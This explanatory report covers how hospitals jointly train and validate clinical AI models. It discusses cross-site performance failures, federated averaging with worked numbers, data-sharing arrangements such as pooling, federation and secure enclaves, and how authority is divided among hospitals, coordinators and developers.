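# Clinical AI development across many hospitals: governing shared data, models and validation

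## What a multi-hospital AI platform does

A clinical AI model is a program that turns a patient's data into something a doctor can act on, such as the probability of pneumonia given a chest X-ray. Developers train it by running an algorithm over past records with known outcomes. The algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called model weights, until the model's outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. A multi-hospital AI platform is the software, agreements and staff through which several hospitals train or test one model together, either by copying records into one place or by sending the model to each hospital. Hospitals collaborate because few see enough cases of an uncommon condition, and because a model trained at one hospital may work badly at another.

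### Why a model can fail at another hospital

An early study of chest X-rays showed that a model can perform worse at hospitals it was not trained on. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, then tested them on images from a hospital network in Indiana. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The model trained on both institutions scored 0.931 on new X-rays from those institutions and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

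The explanation lay mostly in how common pneumonia was at each hospital. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Sorting patients by hospital, without looking at the images, would have given an AUROC of 0.861. A network that the team trained to identify the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the images from those two institutions. The metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the image revealed the hospital, but so did most other regions. Knowing the hospital does not help distinguish between patients within it, and the same pneumonia model scored 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. So the model's performance did not really collapse in Indiana, because its ability to tell the two hospitals apart had inflated the 0.931 score.

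Zech and colleagues then tested that explanation with training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied each hospital's rate. When both hospitals had a rate of 5%, the model scored 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the training hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana contributed only 39 pneumonia images, so its scores are imprecise (the 95% interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885), but the gap between 0.899 and 0.641 is too wide for chance to explain.

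Hospitals also differ in ways that have nothing to do with how common a disease is:

- **Patients.** Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable machines, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. All of Indiana's patients were outpatients.
- **Scanners.** Missaoui, Saadaoui and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology*, list settings that alter the measured brightness and texture of a tumour without any change in the tumour: tube voltage in CT, magnetic field strength in MRI, slice thickness, and the software that reconstructs the picture. Measurements of shape hold up better.
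- **Recording habits.** Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2024), in *Recent methodological advances in federated learning for healthcare*, trace missing values and mismatched variable names to differences in clinical practice. A missing value can itself carry information, since doctors tend to order a test when they are worried. If one hospital measures lactate in everybody and another only in the very sick, the same blank field means different things.

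Disease frequency varies widely even among hospitals of the same kind. In *Protocol Choices Matter More Than the Aggregation Algorithm*, Tertulino, Alencar and Almeida (2026) found in-hospital death rates ranging from 5.3% to 17.5% among intensive-care patients at 49 US hospitals.

The best-known commercial case is a model for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Epic Systems, a large US vendor of medical-record software, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan published a test on close to 40,000 hospital stays and got 0.63. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, much of the difference arose because Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated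 its onset to the moment a clinician intervened. The Michigan team excluded scores that arrived after a clinician had acted. Later tests gave similar results. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies and got 0.65, with AUROCs from 0.54 to 0.72 among the nine hospitals of a single network.

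Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can tune on its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at four health systems and measured AUROCs from 0.82 to 0.92, better than the old version at every site. But the sites needed different alarm thresholds. To catch 60% of sepsis patients, Michigan had to raise an alarm at a score of 14 and Emory Healthcare in Atlanta at 37. With Emory's threshold, Michigan would have missed many more cases.

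### Who controls what

A platform has to settle who holds the records, who can access the model, and who validates it. These questions can have different answers, though people often treat them as a single question about "data sharing". In the test of Epic's second version, each health system kept its own patient records and passed on only results, Epic owned the model, and clinicians and researchers at the health systems tested it. Keeping records at each health system settles who holds them, but not who may copy the model, change it or switch it off. After the first sepsis study, Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, argued for more open-source models, which outsiders can test easily and hospitals can turn off if they prove useless.

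Suppose four hospitals want to predict a complication that affects 2% of their patients. Hospital A has records of 40,000 admissions, B 25,000, C 10,000 and D 5,000. A fifth hospital, E, won't help develop the model but wants to use it. Each of the first four is a data custodian, which means it holds patient records and is responsible for their use. A coordinator runs the shared part of the platform and schedules work across the hospitals. The model developer, perhaps a university team or a company, designs the model and writes the training code. A validator measures how well the finished model performs. Hospital E is the user, and its doctors will see the model's alarms. One institution can hold several of these roles, and hospital A might want to because it has half the records.

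At a rate of 2%, hospital A has about 800 patients with the complication and hospital D about 100. Both are small samples. Patel and colleagues note that Epic recommends at least 35,000 hospital or emergency encounters for tuning its second sepsis model. Only hospital A would reach that number on admissions alone.

### How to tell whether the model works

A model can memorise the patients it learned from, so developers set some records aside before training, called held-out test data, and score the model on those. Tertulino and colleagues put 70% of patients into training, 10% into a set for choosing settings and 20% into the test. They kept all of a patient's stays in the same group so that nobody was in both training and test. (Machine-learning researchers call the 10% group the "validation set", which has little to do with clinical validation.) They included only hospitals with at least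 100 deaths, because a smaller one would have too few to test on. Hospital D, with its 100 complications, would just qualify. Its test set would contain about 20 cases, roughly half as many as Indiana supplied in the pneumonia study.

External validation tests a model on patients from an institution whose records were not used to train it. Local validation tests it on patients at the hospital that intends to use it. A trial run at hospital E is both. A test on hospital A's held-out patients is local validation for A but not external validation, because the model was trained on A's other records. Patel and colleagues advise hospitals to run a model silently at first, hiding its scores from clinicians and comparing them with patients' outcomes.

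AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients. It also depends on what the validator counts. At Emory, the second sepsis model scored 0.90 when each hospital stay was counted once and 0.76 when every score during the stay was counted separately. AUROC doesn't show how many patients a given alarm threshold would catch, so validators also use sensitivity, the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Fazilati, Rajabi and colleagues (2026), in *TRIAGE*, give the example of a test on 1,000 people, of whom 200 have a heart disorder. The test finds 160 of them, a sensitivity of 0.80, and raises 100 false alarms among the other 800, so about 62% of its alarms are right. If only 2% of the 1,000 patients had the condition, as in hospitals A to D, a test with the same sensitivity and false alarm rate would find 16 of the 20 but raise about 122 false alarms, and only about one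 alarm in nine would be right.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed frequencies. Of 100 patients given a 10% risk, for example, about ten develop the complication. A model that predicted twice every patient's true risk at hospital E would have the same AUROC as one that predicted the true risks, but it would mislead the doctors there. Researchers often skip this check. Tertulino and colleagues compared nine earlier peer-reviewed studies of federated learning on health records, and none had reported calibration.

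The Dice score is the usual measure for models that outline something in an image, such as a tumour. It is twice the number of pixels that both the model and an expert marked, divided by the number the model marked plus the number the expert marked, so perfect agreement gives 1. If the expert marks 100 pixels, the model marks 80 and they overlap on 60, the score is 120/180, or about 0.67.

### One round of federated averaging

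Federated learning trains one model on records that stay at each hospital. The standard method, federated averaging, comes from Google, where McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised it for mobile phones. With hospitals in place of phones, one round goes like this:

1. The coordinator sends the current model weights to hospitals A, B, C and D.
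2. Each hospital trains the model on its own records for an agreed number of passes and ends up with slightly different weights.
3. Each hospital sends its new weights back. No patient record leaves the building.
4. The coordinator averages the four versions, counting each hospital in proportion to its records, and the next round begins from the average.

In symbols,

$$w = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_k$$

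where $w_k$ is the version from hospital $k$, $n_k$ is the number of training records there, and $n$ is the total. Real models have thousands or millions of weights, and the coordinator applies the formula to each separately. Take a single one, and suppose that after local training it stands at 0.8 at hospital A, 0.4 at B, 0.2 at C and −0.4 at D. (If every hospital sets aside the same fraction of its records for testing, the shares are the same as for all admissions.)

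| Hospital | Admissions | Share $n_k/n$ | Local value $w_k$ | Share × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.400 |
| B | 25,000 | 0.3125 | 0.4 | 0.125 |
| C | 10,000 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| D | 5,000 | 0.0625 | −0.4 | −0.025 |
| Total | 80,000 | 1 | | **0.525** |

The new value is 0.525, and the four hospitals start the next round from there. A full training run takes many rounds. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) used between 101 and 243 rounds on three medical benchmarks.

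The shares are proportional because the average error over all 80,000 admissions equals the average of the four hospitals' errors, weighted by their shares. If every hospital took just one training step over all its local records, the formula would give exactly the same model as one step on the pooled records. In practice, hospitals take many steps between rounds to reduce communication, so the match is only approximate. The common starting point also matters, so the hospitals cannot simply train in isolation and average their models at the end. When McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition networks from different random starting values, the averaged network performed badly. When both networks started from the same values, the averaged network performed better than either one.

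Hospital D has little effect on the result. Its local value was −0.4, with the opposite sign to every other hospital's. Changing it to +0.4 would have raised the average only from 0.525 to 0.575, whereas the same change of 0.8 at hospital A would have shifted the average by 0.4. D's value may be noise from a small sample, or D may treat older or sicker patients, for whom −0.4 is correct. The formula cannot distinguish the two. Real collaborations can be even more uneven. In one skin-lesion dataset that Malkani used, the largest centre held 53.4% of the training images and the smallest 1.9%.

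*Federated Learning for Epileptic Seizure Prediction Across Heterogeneous EEG Datasets* (2025) reports that federated averaging reached 77.5% accuracy on the combined test data, but only 53.8% and 55.4% at two small, under-represented hospitals. Counting every hospital equally did not solve this problem, as AUROC at those two hospitals stayed below 0.6 with either method. In the example, equal counting would lower the average from 0.525 to 0.25, and D would count as much as A.

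## Choosing where records stay and where models run

Federated averaging is one way for hospitals A to D to build their model. They could also copy their records into one database, work inside a database run by another organization, or train separately and collaborate only on testing. The choice determines what data leaves each hospital and who can see it, and it becomes expensive to reverse once four IT departments have built their systems around it.

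### Moving the records

In a pooled repository, each hospital sends a copy of its records to one database, and the model developer trains on all 80,000 admissions at once. Whoever runs the database can see every record, though usually without names and other direct identifiers. Pooling is the easiest arrangement for the developer, who can plot the data, notice that one hospital records weight in pounds, and fix it the same day. Having images from all the hospitals in one place let Zech and colleagues show that a neural network recognised which hospital each chest X-ray came from.

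Pooled models also tend to be slightly more accurate than federated ones. *Making Cross-Continental Federated Learning Repeatable with FLIP* (Garcia-Dias, Triay Bagur and colleagues, 2026) cites a review by Diniz and colleagues of 160 articles. In that review, pooled models did better in 78% of comparisons on measures that depend on an alarm threshold, such as accuracy, but in only 51% on ranking measures such as AUROC. Where both kinds of model were good enough for clinical use, the median difference was 0.7 to 1.5 percentage points.

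Most of the difficulty comes before training starts. Every data custodian has to agree to hand over a copy, and if one refuses, the model is trained without that hospital's patients. The hospitals also have to keep sending new records, or the database goes out of date. A break-in would expose patients of all four hospitals. A hospital that later withdraws can ask the operator to delete its records, but it can't be sure that every copy is gone.

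A variant is brokered access, in which an institution keeps a de-identified copy of its records in a controlled computing environment and lets outside developers work there. The Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, began building one in 2019. *Accelerating AI innovation in healthcare* (Yu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mayo Clinic Platform holds records of more than 15.1 million patients, including 1.65 billion clinical notes. Software that combines fixed rules with deep learning finds identifying details in the records and replaces them. Researchers pay a subscription and log in to a cloud workspace, where they train their models and can see individual patients' histories without names.

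Work can go quickly in such an environment. For a model of heart complications after liver transplants, a researcher who knew the database needed about a week to collect records for roughly 15,000 patients. Training then took about ten minutes on six processor cores, without a graphics processor (GPU). But all the authors work at Mayo, and their four demonstration projects mainly show that researchers can use the platform. The team had not yet used the platform to bring any of the four into clinical use.

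Brokered access can fail at de-identification, because software that misses one name in a million will still miss many across 1.65 billion notes. It also ties the developer to one provider's prices and rules. A subscription would give hospitals A to D access to the records of Mayo's patients, but they want a model that works on their own patients. Partner medical centres can contribute de-identified records to Mayo's network, so the four hospitals could in principle join it, but each would then face many of the same questions as with pooling.

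### Moving the model

Federated learning leaves the records at each hospital, and most projects run it through a central hub. FLIP, an open-source platform from King's College London and the Thai hospital group Bangkok Dusit Medical Services, is typical. The coordinator runs the hub in the cloud, and each hospital runs a node on its own machines. The node regularly checks the hub for approved work, so the hospital does not have to open its firewall to incoming connections. It sends weight updates, patient counts, performance scores and logs back to the hub. The coordinator can see these but not the records.

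This alone does not make the arrangement private, because even summary information or a trained model can reveal something sensitive. Canada's Digital Health & Discovery Platform (DHDP), a national network with a similar design, acknowledges this risk in *A health data sharing platform putting federated learning into action*.

Getting each hospital ready takes much more work than any single project, according to Garcia-Dias and colleagues. Hospital staff must install the node, pass a security review, convert local records to a shared format and connect the image archive. After that, a new project takes one database query and an upload of the training code.

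Running costs depend on the slowest hospital. When the FLIP team trained a model across one site in the UK and one in Thailand, 50 rounds took about 11.2 hours. A typical round lasted 746 seconds. The Thai machine was busy for 738 of them and the UK machine for 130, so the UK machine spent about ten minutes of every round waiting. Distance had little to do with it, because transferring the model took less than a second. (The X-rays in this test were AI-generated and easy to classify, so it says nothing about accuracy on real patients.)

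If the coordinating server goes down, training stops everywhere. It would be worse if an attacker took the server over. MONAI, a toolkit for medical-imaging AI, includes a client program that hospitals can run with six of the main federated systems. A security advisory in August 2026 warned that an attacker who controlled the coordinating server could run code on the hospitals' machines. The attacker might then be able to reach the records stored there. Other failures are harder to notice. Because of a preprocessing mistake in FLIP, a model once received sideways X-rays, which lowered every score without producing an error message. A developer with pooled images might have noticed the problem by opening a few.

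Peer-to-peer training removes the permanent hub. In Swarm Learning, the best-known version, the hospitals exchange model weights among themselves and elect a leader each round to merge them. Training can continue if any one hospital drops out. Records stay at each hospital with or without a hub, so removing the hub does not hide them any better.

The hospitals lose a single place to record who approved what and to watch for trouble. Each also takes on more technical work. If any hospital may become leader, every pair needs a working connection, so $n$ hospitals need $n(n-1)/2$ connections instead of $n$. That is six instead of four for hospitals A to D, but 703 instead of 38 for a network of 38. Swarm Learning also still depends on a central component, because its software can't run without a licence server from the vendor, Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

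In federated evaluation, the coordinator sends a finished model to each hospital, which scores it on local patients and returns only the scores. Because hospitals return no weights, they can't alter the model, by accident or on purpose. FLIP treats training and evaluation as separate kinds of job, so a hospital knows which one it is approving. MedPerf, another open-source system, does only evaluation. Evaluation takes one pass over the records instead of the dozens of rounds used in training, but each hospital still has to select the right patients and convert their records, so it saves less work than it seems to. If the model fails at hospital D, evaluation can't fix it, and the four hospitals learn little about why it failed.

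### Hiding both the model and the records

With federated learning or evaluation, the hospital receives a copy of the model. A company that regards its weights as a trade secret may object. A secure enclave can keep the model hidden from the hospital by running the computation in a part of a processor whose memory even the machine's owner cannot read. The hospital encrypts its records and the developer encrypts the model. Before either releases a key, the processor signs a statement identifying exactly which program it is running (attestation). If both sides agreed to that program, they release their keys. The enclave then decrypts the records and the model, runs the program and outputs only the agreed result. EscrowAI, a commercial product, tests models on hospital records in this way.

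Enclaves need particular processors and people who can manage encryption keys, and debugging is slow because nobody can look inside them. Their security also depends on the chip's design. In 2018, researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract secret keys from Intel's enclaves. An enclave protects the computation while it runs but does not make the result safe to release, because if a model has memorised a patient's details, they are still in the model when it leaves the enclave.

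| Arrangement | What moves | Who can see patient records | Main cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled repository | Copies of records, to one database | The operator and approved developers | Agreement from every hospital | One break-in exposes all the hospitals' patients |
| Brokered access | Developers and their code, to a de-identified copy | The host and its subscribers, who see no names | Subscriptions and de-identification | Software misses identifiers; users depend on one provider |
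| Federated learning through a hub | Model to hospitals, weight updates back | Each hospital sees only its own | Staff and hardware at every hospital | Hub outage or hijack; unnoticed data errors |
| Peer-to-peer training | Weights, between hospitals | Each hospital sees only its own | The same, plus more networking | No central audit trail; harder for small hospitals |
| Federated evaluation | Finished model to hospitals, scores back | Each hospital sees only its own | Record preparation, then one pass | Reveals a bad model without improving it |
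| Secure enclave | Encrypted records and encrypted model, to protected hardware | Nobody but the hospital that supplied them | Special processors and key management | Hardware flaws; results that leak |

Hospitals can combine these arrangements. Two hospitals might pool their records and then join a federation as one participant, or a coordinator might average weight updates inside an enclave.

### Four questions for hospitals A to D

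The hospitals can narrow the choice by asking four questions in order.

1. **Is pooling lawful and acceptable to every hospital?** If so, they should probably pool, since the developer can inspect the data and the model is likely to be at least as good. Lawful and acceptable are separate tests. Suppose hospital C's lawyers see no legal obstacle but its board refuses to let records leave. That rules out a four-way pool. Garcia-Dias and colleagues think this is the usual outcome, because laws or contracts so often stand in the way, and that the realistic alternative to a federated model is a single-hospital model. On that comparison the review by Diniz and colleagues favours collaboration: models trained without pooling beat single-hospital models on accuracy in 83% of comparisons.
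2. **Do they need to train a model, or only to test one?** Hospital A has about 800 patients with the complication and may already have a model of its own. The others can score it on their patients first. If it works everywhere, they don't need to train anything. If it doesn't, little of the effort goes to waste, because training requires the same converted records. Suppose A's model does well at B and badly at C and D, so the four decide to train a new one.
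3. **Which hospitals have the staff and hardware?** A model that uses only admission records needs little computing power, as Mayo's ten-minute training run suggests. Imaging models need far more. Staff are likely to be the tighter limit at a small hospital. Suppose D can spare people for one round of testing but can't look after a node through months of training. Hospitals A, B and C would then train on 75,000 admissions, 94% of the total, with about 1,500 cases. All of D's 100 or so cases become available for external validation, compared with about 20 if D had taken part in training and set aside a fifth. The drawback is that the model learns nothing from D's patients, for whom A's model had already failed.
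4. **Whom do they trust to coordinate?** Hospital A has the most staff, but it also holds half the records, and B and C may not want it to run the schedule as well. A university that holds none of the records is an obvious alternative. If the hospitals can't agree on anyone, peer-to-peer training would avoid the problem, provided each can manage the extra technical work. If the developer is a company that won't hand over its weights, they need an enclave.

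Given these answers, the four hospitals end up with a hub at a university, federated learning at A, B and C, and federated evaluation at D. If C's board had answered differently, they would have ended up with a pooled repository and avoided most of the engineering.

The third question needs the most care, because it is tempting to drop every hospital that finds participation difficult. Large teaching hospitals are the most likely to have spare engineers. If a network trains only where staff are available, it will train its model mostly on those hospitals' patient records, and may then offer the model to hospitals like D.

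### Training software and full platforms

Hospitals that choose federated learning need software for it, and products with similar names differ in how much they do. A training engine sends out the model, averages the updates and secures the traffic. Flower and NVIDIA FLARE are the two most active engines. A platform adds software around an engine to find eligible patients, fetch their scans from the hospital's archive and record who authorised the project. FLIP, for example, runs on either FLARE or Flower and won't start a job at a hospital that has not approved it. Commercial platforms may use the same open-source components. For example, Rhino trains with FLARE, and Apheris trains with Kaapana, a German imaging platform.

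The FLIP team's paper also contains the most detailed recent comparison of these products. Garcia-Dias and colleagues examined 31 systems, including their own. They read the public source code as it stood on 5 September 2026 and marked eight capabilities, including retrieving images on demand and recording each hospital's approval, as present, partial or missing. When the code and the published description disagreed, they based the score on the code. When they could not find the code, they scored the published claims and flagged the result as unverified.

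Several descriptions were out of date when checked against the code. Substra's developers had described it as logging every operation on a distributed ledger, which is hard to tamper with. They removed the ledger in February 2024 and now keep the history in an ordinary central database. TrainTracks has a detailed published design for tracing how a model was trained, but no public code.

The scores need some caution, since FLIP's developers were rating their own product. FLIP earned at least partial credit for seven of the eight capabilities, more than any other system, and lacked only peer-to-peer training. The developers also chose the eight capabilities, and several match features they present as new in FLIP. They scored a version of FLIP released on 29 September, more than three weeks after the cut-off for the other systems. That version added rules that each hospital can set to block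 a query, and enforcing such rules is one of the eight capabilities. The developers disclose the later date and say where rivals do better. For example, DataSHIELD, a system for running statistics across hospitals, has stricter built-in limits on what results may reveal.

Their figures on software maintenance are easier to check, because anyone can count the changes to a public code repository. They collected these on 25 September 2026:

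| Engine | Code changes in 12 months | Latest release | GitHub stars | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | 1,696 | September 2026 | 7,147 | Active |
| NVIDIA FLARE | 973 | September 2026 | 975 | Active |
| Fed-BioMed | 382 | August 2026 | 93 | Active |
| FEDn | 20 | September 2026 | 169 | Now a commercial product |
| OpenFL | 3 | June 2025 | 843 | Closing; sends users to Flower |
| Substra | 0 | October 2024 | 278 | Dormant |
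| FATE | 0 | July 2024 | 6,097 | Dormant |
| FedML | 0 | None listed | 4,064 | Dormant; no longer installs on supported versions of Python |

The paper counts four of the eight engines as no longer viable open-source projects but describes five. The discrepancy probably comes from FEDn, whose owners still release the part that participating sites run but distribute the server part commercially. The paper rates only Flower, FLARE and Fed-BioMed as active. Popularity is a poor guide to which engines are active, since FATE and FedML have the second and third most stars but aren't rated active. An abandoned engine is a security problem for a hospital as well as an inconvenience, because a flaw like the one found in MONAI may never be fixed.

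### Installed sites and sites that have trained together

Announcements of federated networks usually give the number of hospitals that have installed the software, but the number that have trained a model together can be much smaller. RACOON, a German radiology network, has installed the Kaapana software at all 38 of the country's university hospitals, which hold more than 14,000 curated CT datasets. Its published federated training used 582 lung scans from six of those hospitals.

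The gap is wider for CODA, a platform in Québec. Eight hospitals with 1.09 million patients have installed it, and three have used it to run statistics on real records. To demonstrate federated learning, its developers divided MIMIC, a public collection of intensive-care records from a single Boston hospital, among four simulated sites. The sites therefore shared equipment and recording habits. This simulation can show that the software runs, but it leaves out the differences between hospitals that make the real task hard.

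| Network | Sites with the software | Sites in published live training |
|---|---|---|
| FeTS (brain tumours, six continents) | 71 | 71 |
| RACOON (Germany) | 38 | 6 |
| CODA (Québec) | 8 | None; simulated |
| FLA³ (blood counts, four countries) | 5 | 2 |
| FLIP (UK and Thailand) | 2 | 2, on AI-generated X-rays |

FeTS is the clear exception. Dozens of hospitals used it to train one model together on 6,314 cases. But its developers built it on their own copy of OpenFL, and nobody has changed its user interface code since October 2023. A group that wanted to repeat this today would have to revive that software or start again with another framework.

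Most teams build their federated learning software from scratch. Li and colleagues reviewed 107 studies of federated learning in health care, and Garcia-Dias and colleagues report that 78 of them used custom-built software and 13 used an open-source framework. Only ten of the 107 described a real deployment across separate clinical institutions. The teams that wrote their own code had some reason to, since many existing engines have been abandoned by their developers. But the next group of hospitals can seldom reuse that work and has to repeat the installation and security reviews.

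### Public programmes in 2026

Two governments are paying for shared infrastructure that many projects could use, and Canada's is further along. The Terry Fox Research Institute, a cancer research organisation, leads DHDP, which has received 49 million Canadian dollars in federal funding, according to ICT&health's *Canada builds national health data network for AI*. DHDP has a central hub and a node at each hospital. The hub receives only table names, record counts and date ranges. A researcher in Vancouver can use these to learn that hospitals in Montreal and Toronto hold relevant breast cancer records, but needs each hospital's approval before sending any analysis to its node.

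In September 2026 the Terry Fox Research Institute chose 14 projects, involving 55 partners, from more than 200 expressions of interest. DHDP's *Terry Fox Research Institute announces pan-Canadian project teams* puts their total value at 40.9 million Canadian dollars. The projects range from detecting cancer during surgery to eye care in remote communities. The teams had funding approval but no results yet, and ICT&health notes that any benefit to patients would still need clinical validation.

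A second funding round, worth about 70 million dollars, opened on 4 November. Its terms address the problem that kept hospital D out of training. According to DHDP's *Digital Health Innovation Fund 2026 Competition II*, hospitals that supply data will get help preparing their records and installing a node. But the programme reimburses costs, so a small hospital still has to find the money first. Each team must also include a Canadian company with fewer than 499 employees. Projects can run only from July 2027 to September 2028, which leaves 15 months for work that depends on several hospitals' approvals.

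The American programme is newer and less clearly defined. On 16 November 2026 the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government funder, announced Harbor Health Cloud, a marketplace for radiology images and pathology slides. Boston Children's Hospital and the University of Utah are among its leaders. Bruce (2026), in *Boston Children’s, U of Utah land up to $42M for medical AI*, reports that the award is worth up to 42 million US dollars and that the images never leave the hospitals. The marketplace is meant to bring together enough cases of uncommon conditions. Rafid Fadul, the agency's chief medical officer, gave the example of acoustic neuromas, tumours that a single hospital sees only occasionally.

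It isn't yet clear which arrangement Harbor will use. Deans (2026), in *ARPA-H backs a national marketplace for hospital scans and pathology slides*, reports that the award will give developers access to de-identified images, but quotes no technical design. That could mean brokered access, where developers open and inspect images on each hospital's own machines, or federated learning, where they send code and get back only weight updates. Images would stay at the hospital either way, but developers would see far more with brokered access. The announcement also left out the fees, the terms for taking part and the rules on who may request access. Fadul suggested that a rural hospital could contribute images it already pays to store and gain tools for studying them. Deans points out that whether hospitals with few staff can do so depends on those missing terms.

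## Dividing authority among hospitals, coordinator and developers

Hospitals A to D now plan to use a hub at a university, train models at A, B and C, and test them at D. They still have to agree who may do what on the platform. If they don't, the software's default settings will apply.

Suppose the team at hospital A that built the earlier model also writes the training code for the new one. This is sensible because the team knows the problem, but it makes hospital A both the largest data custodian and the model developer. These roles conflict because a custodian wants tighter limits on what outside code can do than a developer does.

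### Seven decisions that need an owner

In the division below, each hospital decides alone about its own records and machines, and all four decide together about anything that affects them all.

| Decision | Who decides | What goes wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting a hospital | A, B, C and D, with one vote each | If the university decides alone, it can add a hospital whose faulty records damage the model for everyone |
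| Approving a project | Each hospital, for its own records | If the university can approve on a hospital's behalf, the hospital has no real power to refuse |
| Releasing patient counts | Each hospital, which sets the smallest count its node will release | If the researcher sets the minimum, small groups of patients become identifiable |
| Running outside code | The head of IT security at each hospital | If A's team can install code without review, one mistake or stolen password exposes records at B and C |
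| Receiving model weights | A, B and C receive them for training and D for testing; all four must agree before anyone else does | If the university can pass the weights on, hospital E may start using a model that nobody has tested |
| Holding test data | Each hospital holds its own; D's staff run the final test | If A's team can see the test patients, it can tune the model to them |
| Stopping a run | Any hospital at its own site; the university everywhere | If only A's team can stop a run, B and C cannot protect their own systems |

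Hospital A has 40,000 of the 75,000 admissions at the three training hospitals, or 53%. It might therefore object that it should have most of the votes, but votes in proportion to records would let it decide everything alone. Four equal votes can produce a tie, and the simplest rule is that a tie leaves things as they are.

A hospital can join a collaboration without receiving every right. *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* (Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration in which two hospitals admit a third that may send training updates but may not use the finished model. The software checked each request in about 1.2 milliseconds and signed a record of the decision. The third hospital's updates raised the share of cancer-related tissue images the model recognised from 50.2% to 67.4%, but this gain has little bearing on real hospitals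 because the team had divided a public image collection among the three. The separation of rights is more useful here, because Hospital E wants the opposite arrangement, to use the model without contributing. The four hospitals should therefore list contributing and using as separate permissions.

Partners also need rules for when a hospital leaves. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* recommends that they agree in advance on which rights and obligations survive a hospital's departure, what happens when patients withdraw consent, and how to report a breach. Hospital C can stop sending updates at any time, but the model's current weights already reflect its patients' data. An agreement that only lets C withdraw doesn't settle whether the others may keep those weights.

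### When one party holds two roles

Suppose A's team can score models on hospital D's patients whenever it likes. It trains 20 versions, each of which would catch 70% of patients with the complication in the long run. Hospital D has only about 100 such patients, so the measured sensitivity of any one version varies by chance, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

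or 4.6 percentage points. If the team scores all 20 and reports the best, it can expect to report about 79%, assuming the versions err independently. Similar versions miss many of the same patients, so the real inflation would be smaller, but it would still make the model look better than it is. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. If D's staff hold the records and score one version that the team has committed to in advance, the expected result is 70%.

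Patient counts create a similar problem when the person requesting them also sets the limits. A researcher might ask hospital D how many patients had the complication and get 100, then ask how many had it and were not born on a certain date and get 99. Both counts are far above any sensible minimum, but the difference between them describes one person. Someone at the hospital has to review the sequence of queries, because a researcher in a hurry has little reason to. Garcia-Dias and colleagues note that in DataSHIELD, the system for running statistics across hospitals, analysts can read the limits but only the data custodian can change them. They also report that MedPerf, the evaluation system, prevents a party from approving its own proposals.

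Choosing when to stop training can also let a developer favor its own hospital. A model's performance changes from round to round, and it changes differently at different hospitals. If hospital A's team alone decides when training ends, it will probably stop when the model performs best on A's patients, because those are the only patients it can see.

### A coordinating centre that also takes part

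The Cancer AI Alliance joins four US institutions: Dana-Farber Cancer Institute, Fred Hutch Cancer Center, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and Johns Hopkins. According to Fred Hutch's *Cancer centers launch Cancer AI Alliance to unlock discoveries, transform care* (2024), Fred Hutch led the formation of the alliance, secured its initial funding and serves as its coordinating centre. The alliance started with more than US$40 million, and its backers include Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft and NVIDIA. A committee of representatives from the cancer centres sets the criteria for new members, so the companies formally have no vote on who joins.

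The platform opened in October 2025. According to Dana-Farber, the centres together hold de-identified records for more than 1 million patients, and each centre keeps its own. The platform does not return results that cover fewer than five patients, according to TechTarget's *CAIA turns to federated learning, AI agents for cancer research*.

The four centres launched eight pilot projects to test the platform, two from each. One comes from Clemens Grassberger, a radiation oncology researcher at Fred Hutch, who wants to predict which cancers that have spread to bone need early radiation. According to Fred Hutch, he will choose a model design using its records and send it to the other centres. Federated training will then use roughly 70% of each centre's de-identified data, and the centres will test the updated model on the remaining 30%. Projects run under protocols that an ethics board has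 approved.

Each centre therefore holds its own test data, as in the table above. But all the centres in the study also train the model, so these tests are local validation. For external validation, the alliance would need a fifth centre or one that took no part in the training.

Fred Hutch coordinates the platform, holds part of the data and develops models in two of the eight projects. Its chief data officer, Jeff Leek, is also the alliance's founder and scientific director and sits on its steering committee, according to the Cancer AI Alliance. Such overlap is natural in a young collaboration, where somebody has to do the work before there is an organisation to do it. There is no sign that it has caused harm, but it would matter in a dispute between Fred Hutch and another member. Memorial Sloan Kettering's *MSK and the Cancer AI Alliance (CAIA)* names two MSK staff members on the steering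 committee, so Fred Hutch does not govern alone. The centres mention a shared legal and governance structure in their announcements but do not explain whether members vote on projects from their own institution.

Those rules will matter more as the alliance grows. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Johns Hopkins Researchers Launch Projects Under the Cancer AI Alliance* (2025) reports that the alliance's leaders hoped to add more centres and reach dozens of models within a year.

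### Permissions that the software enforces

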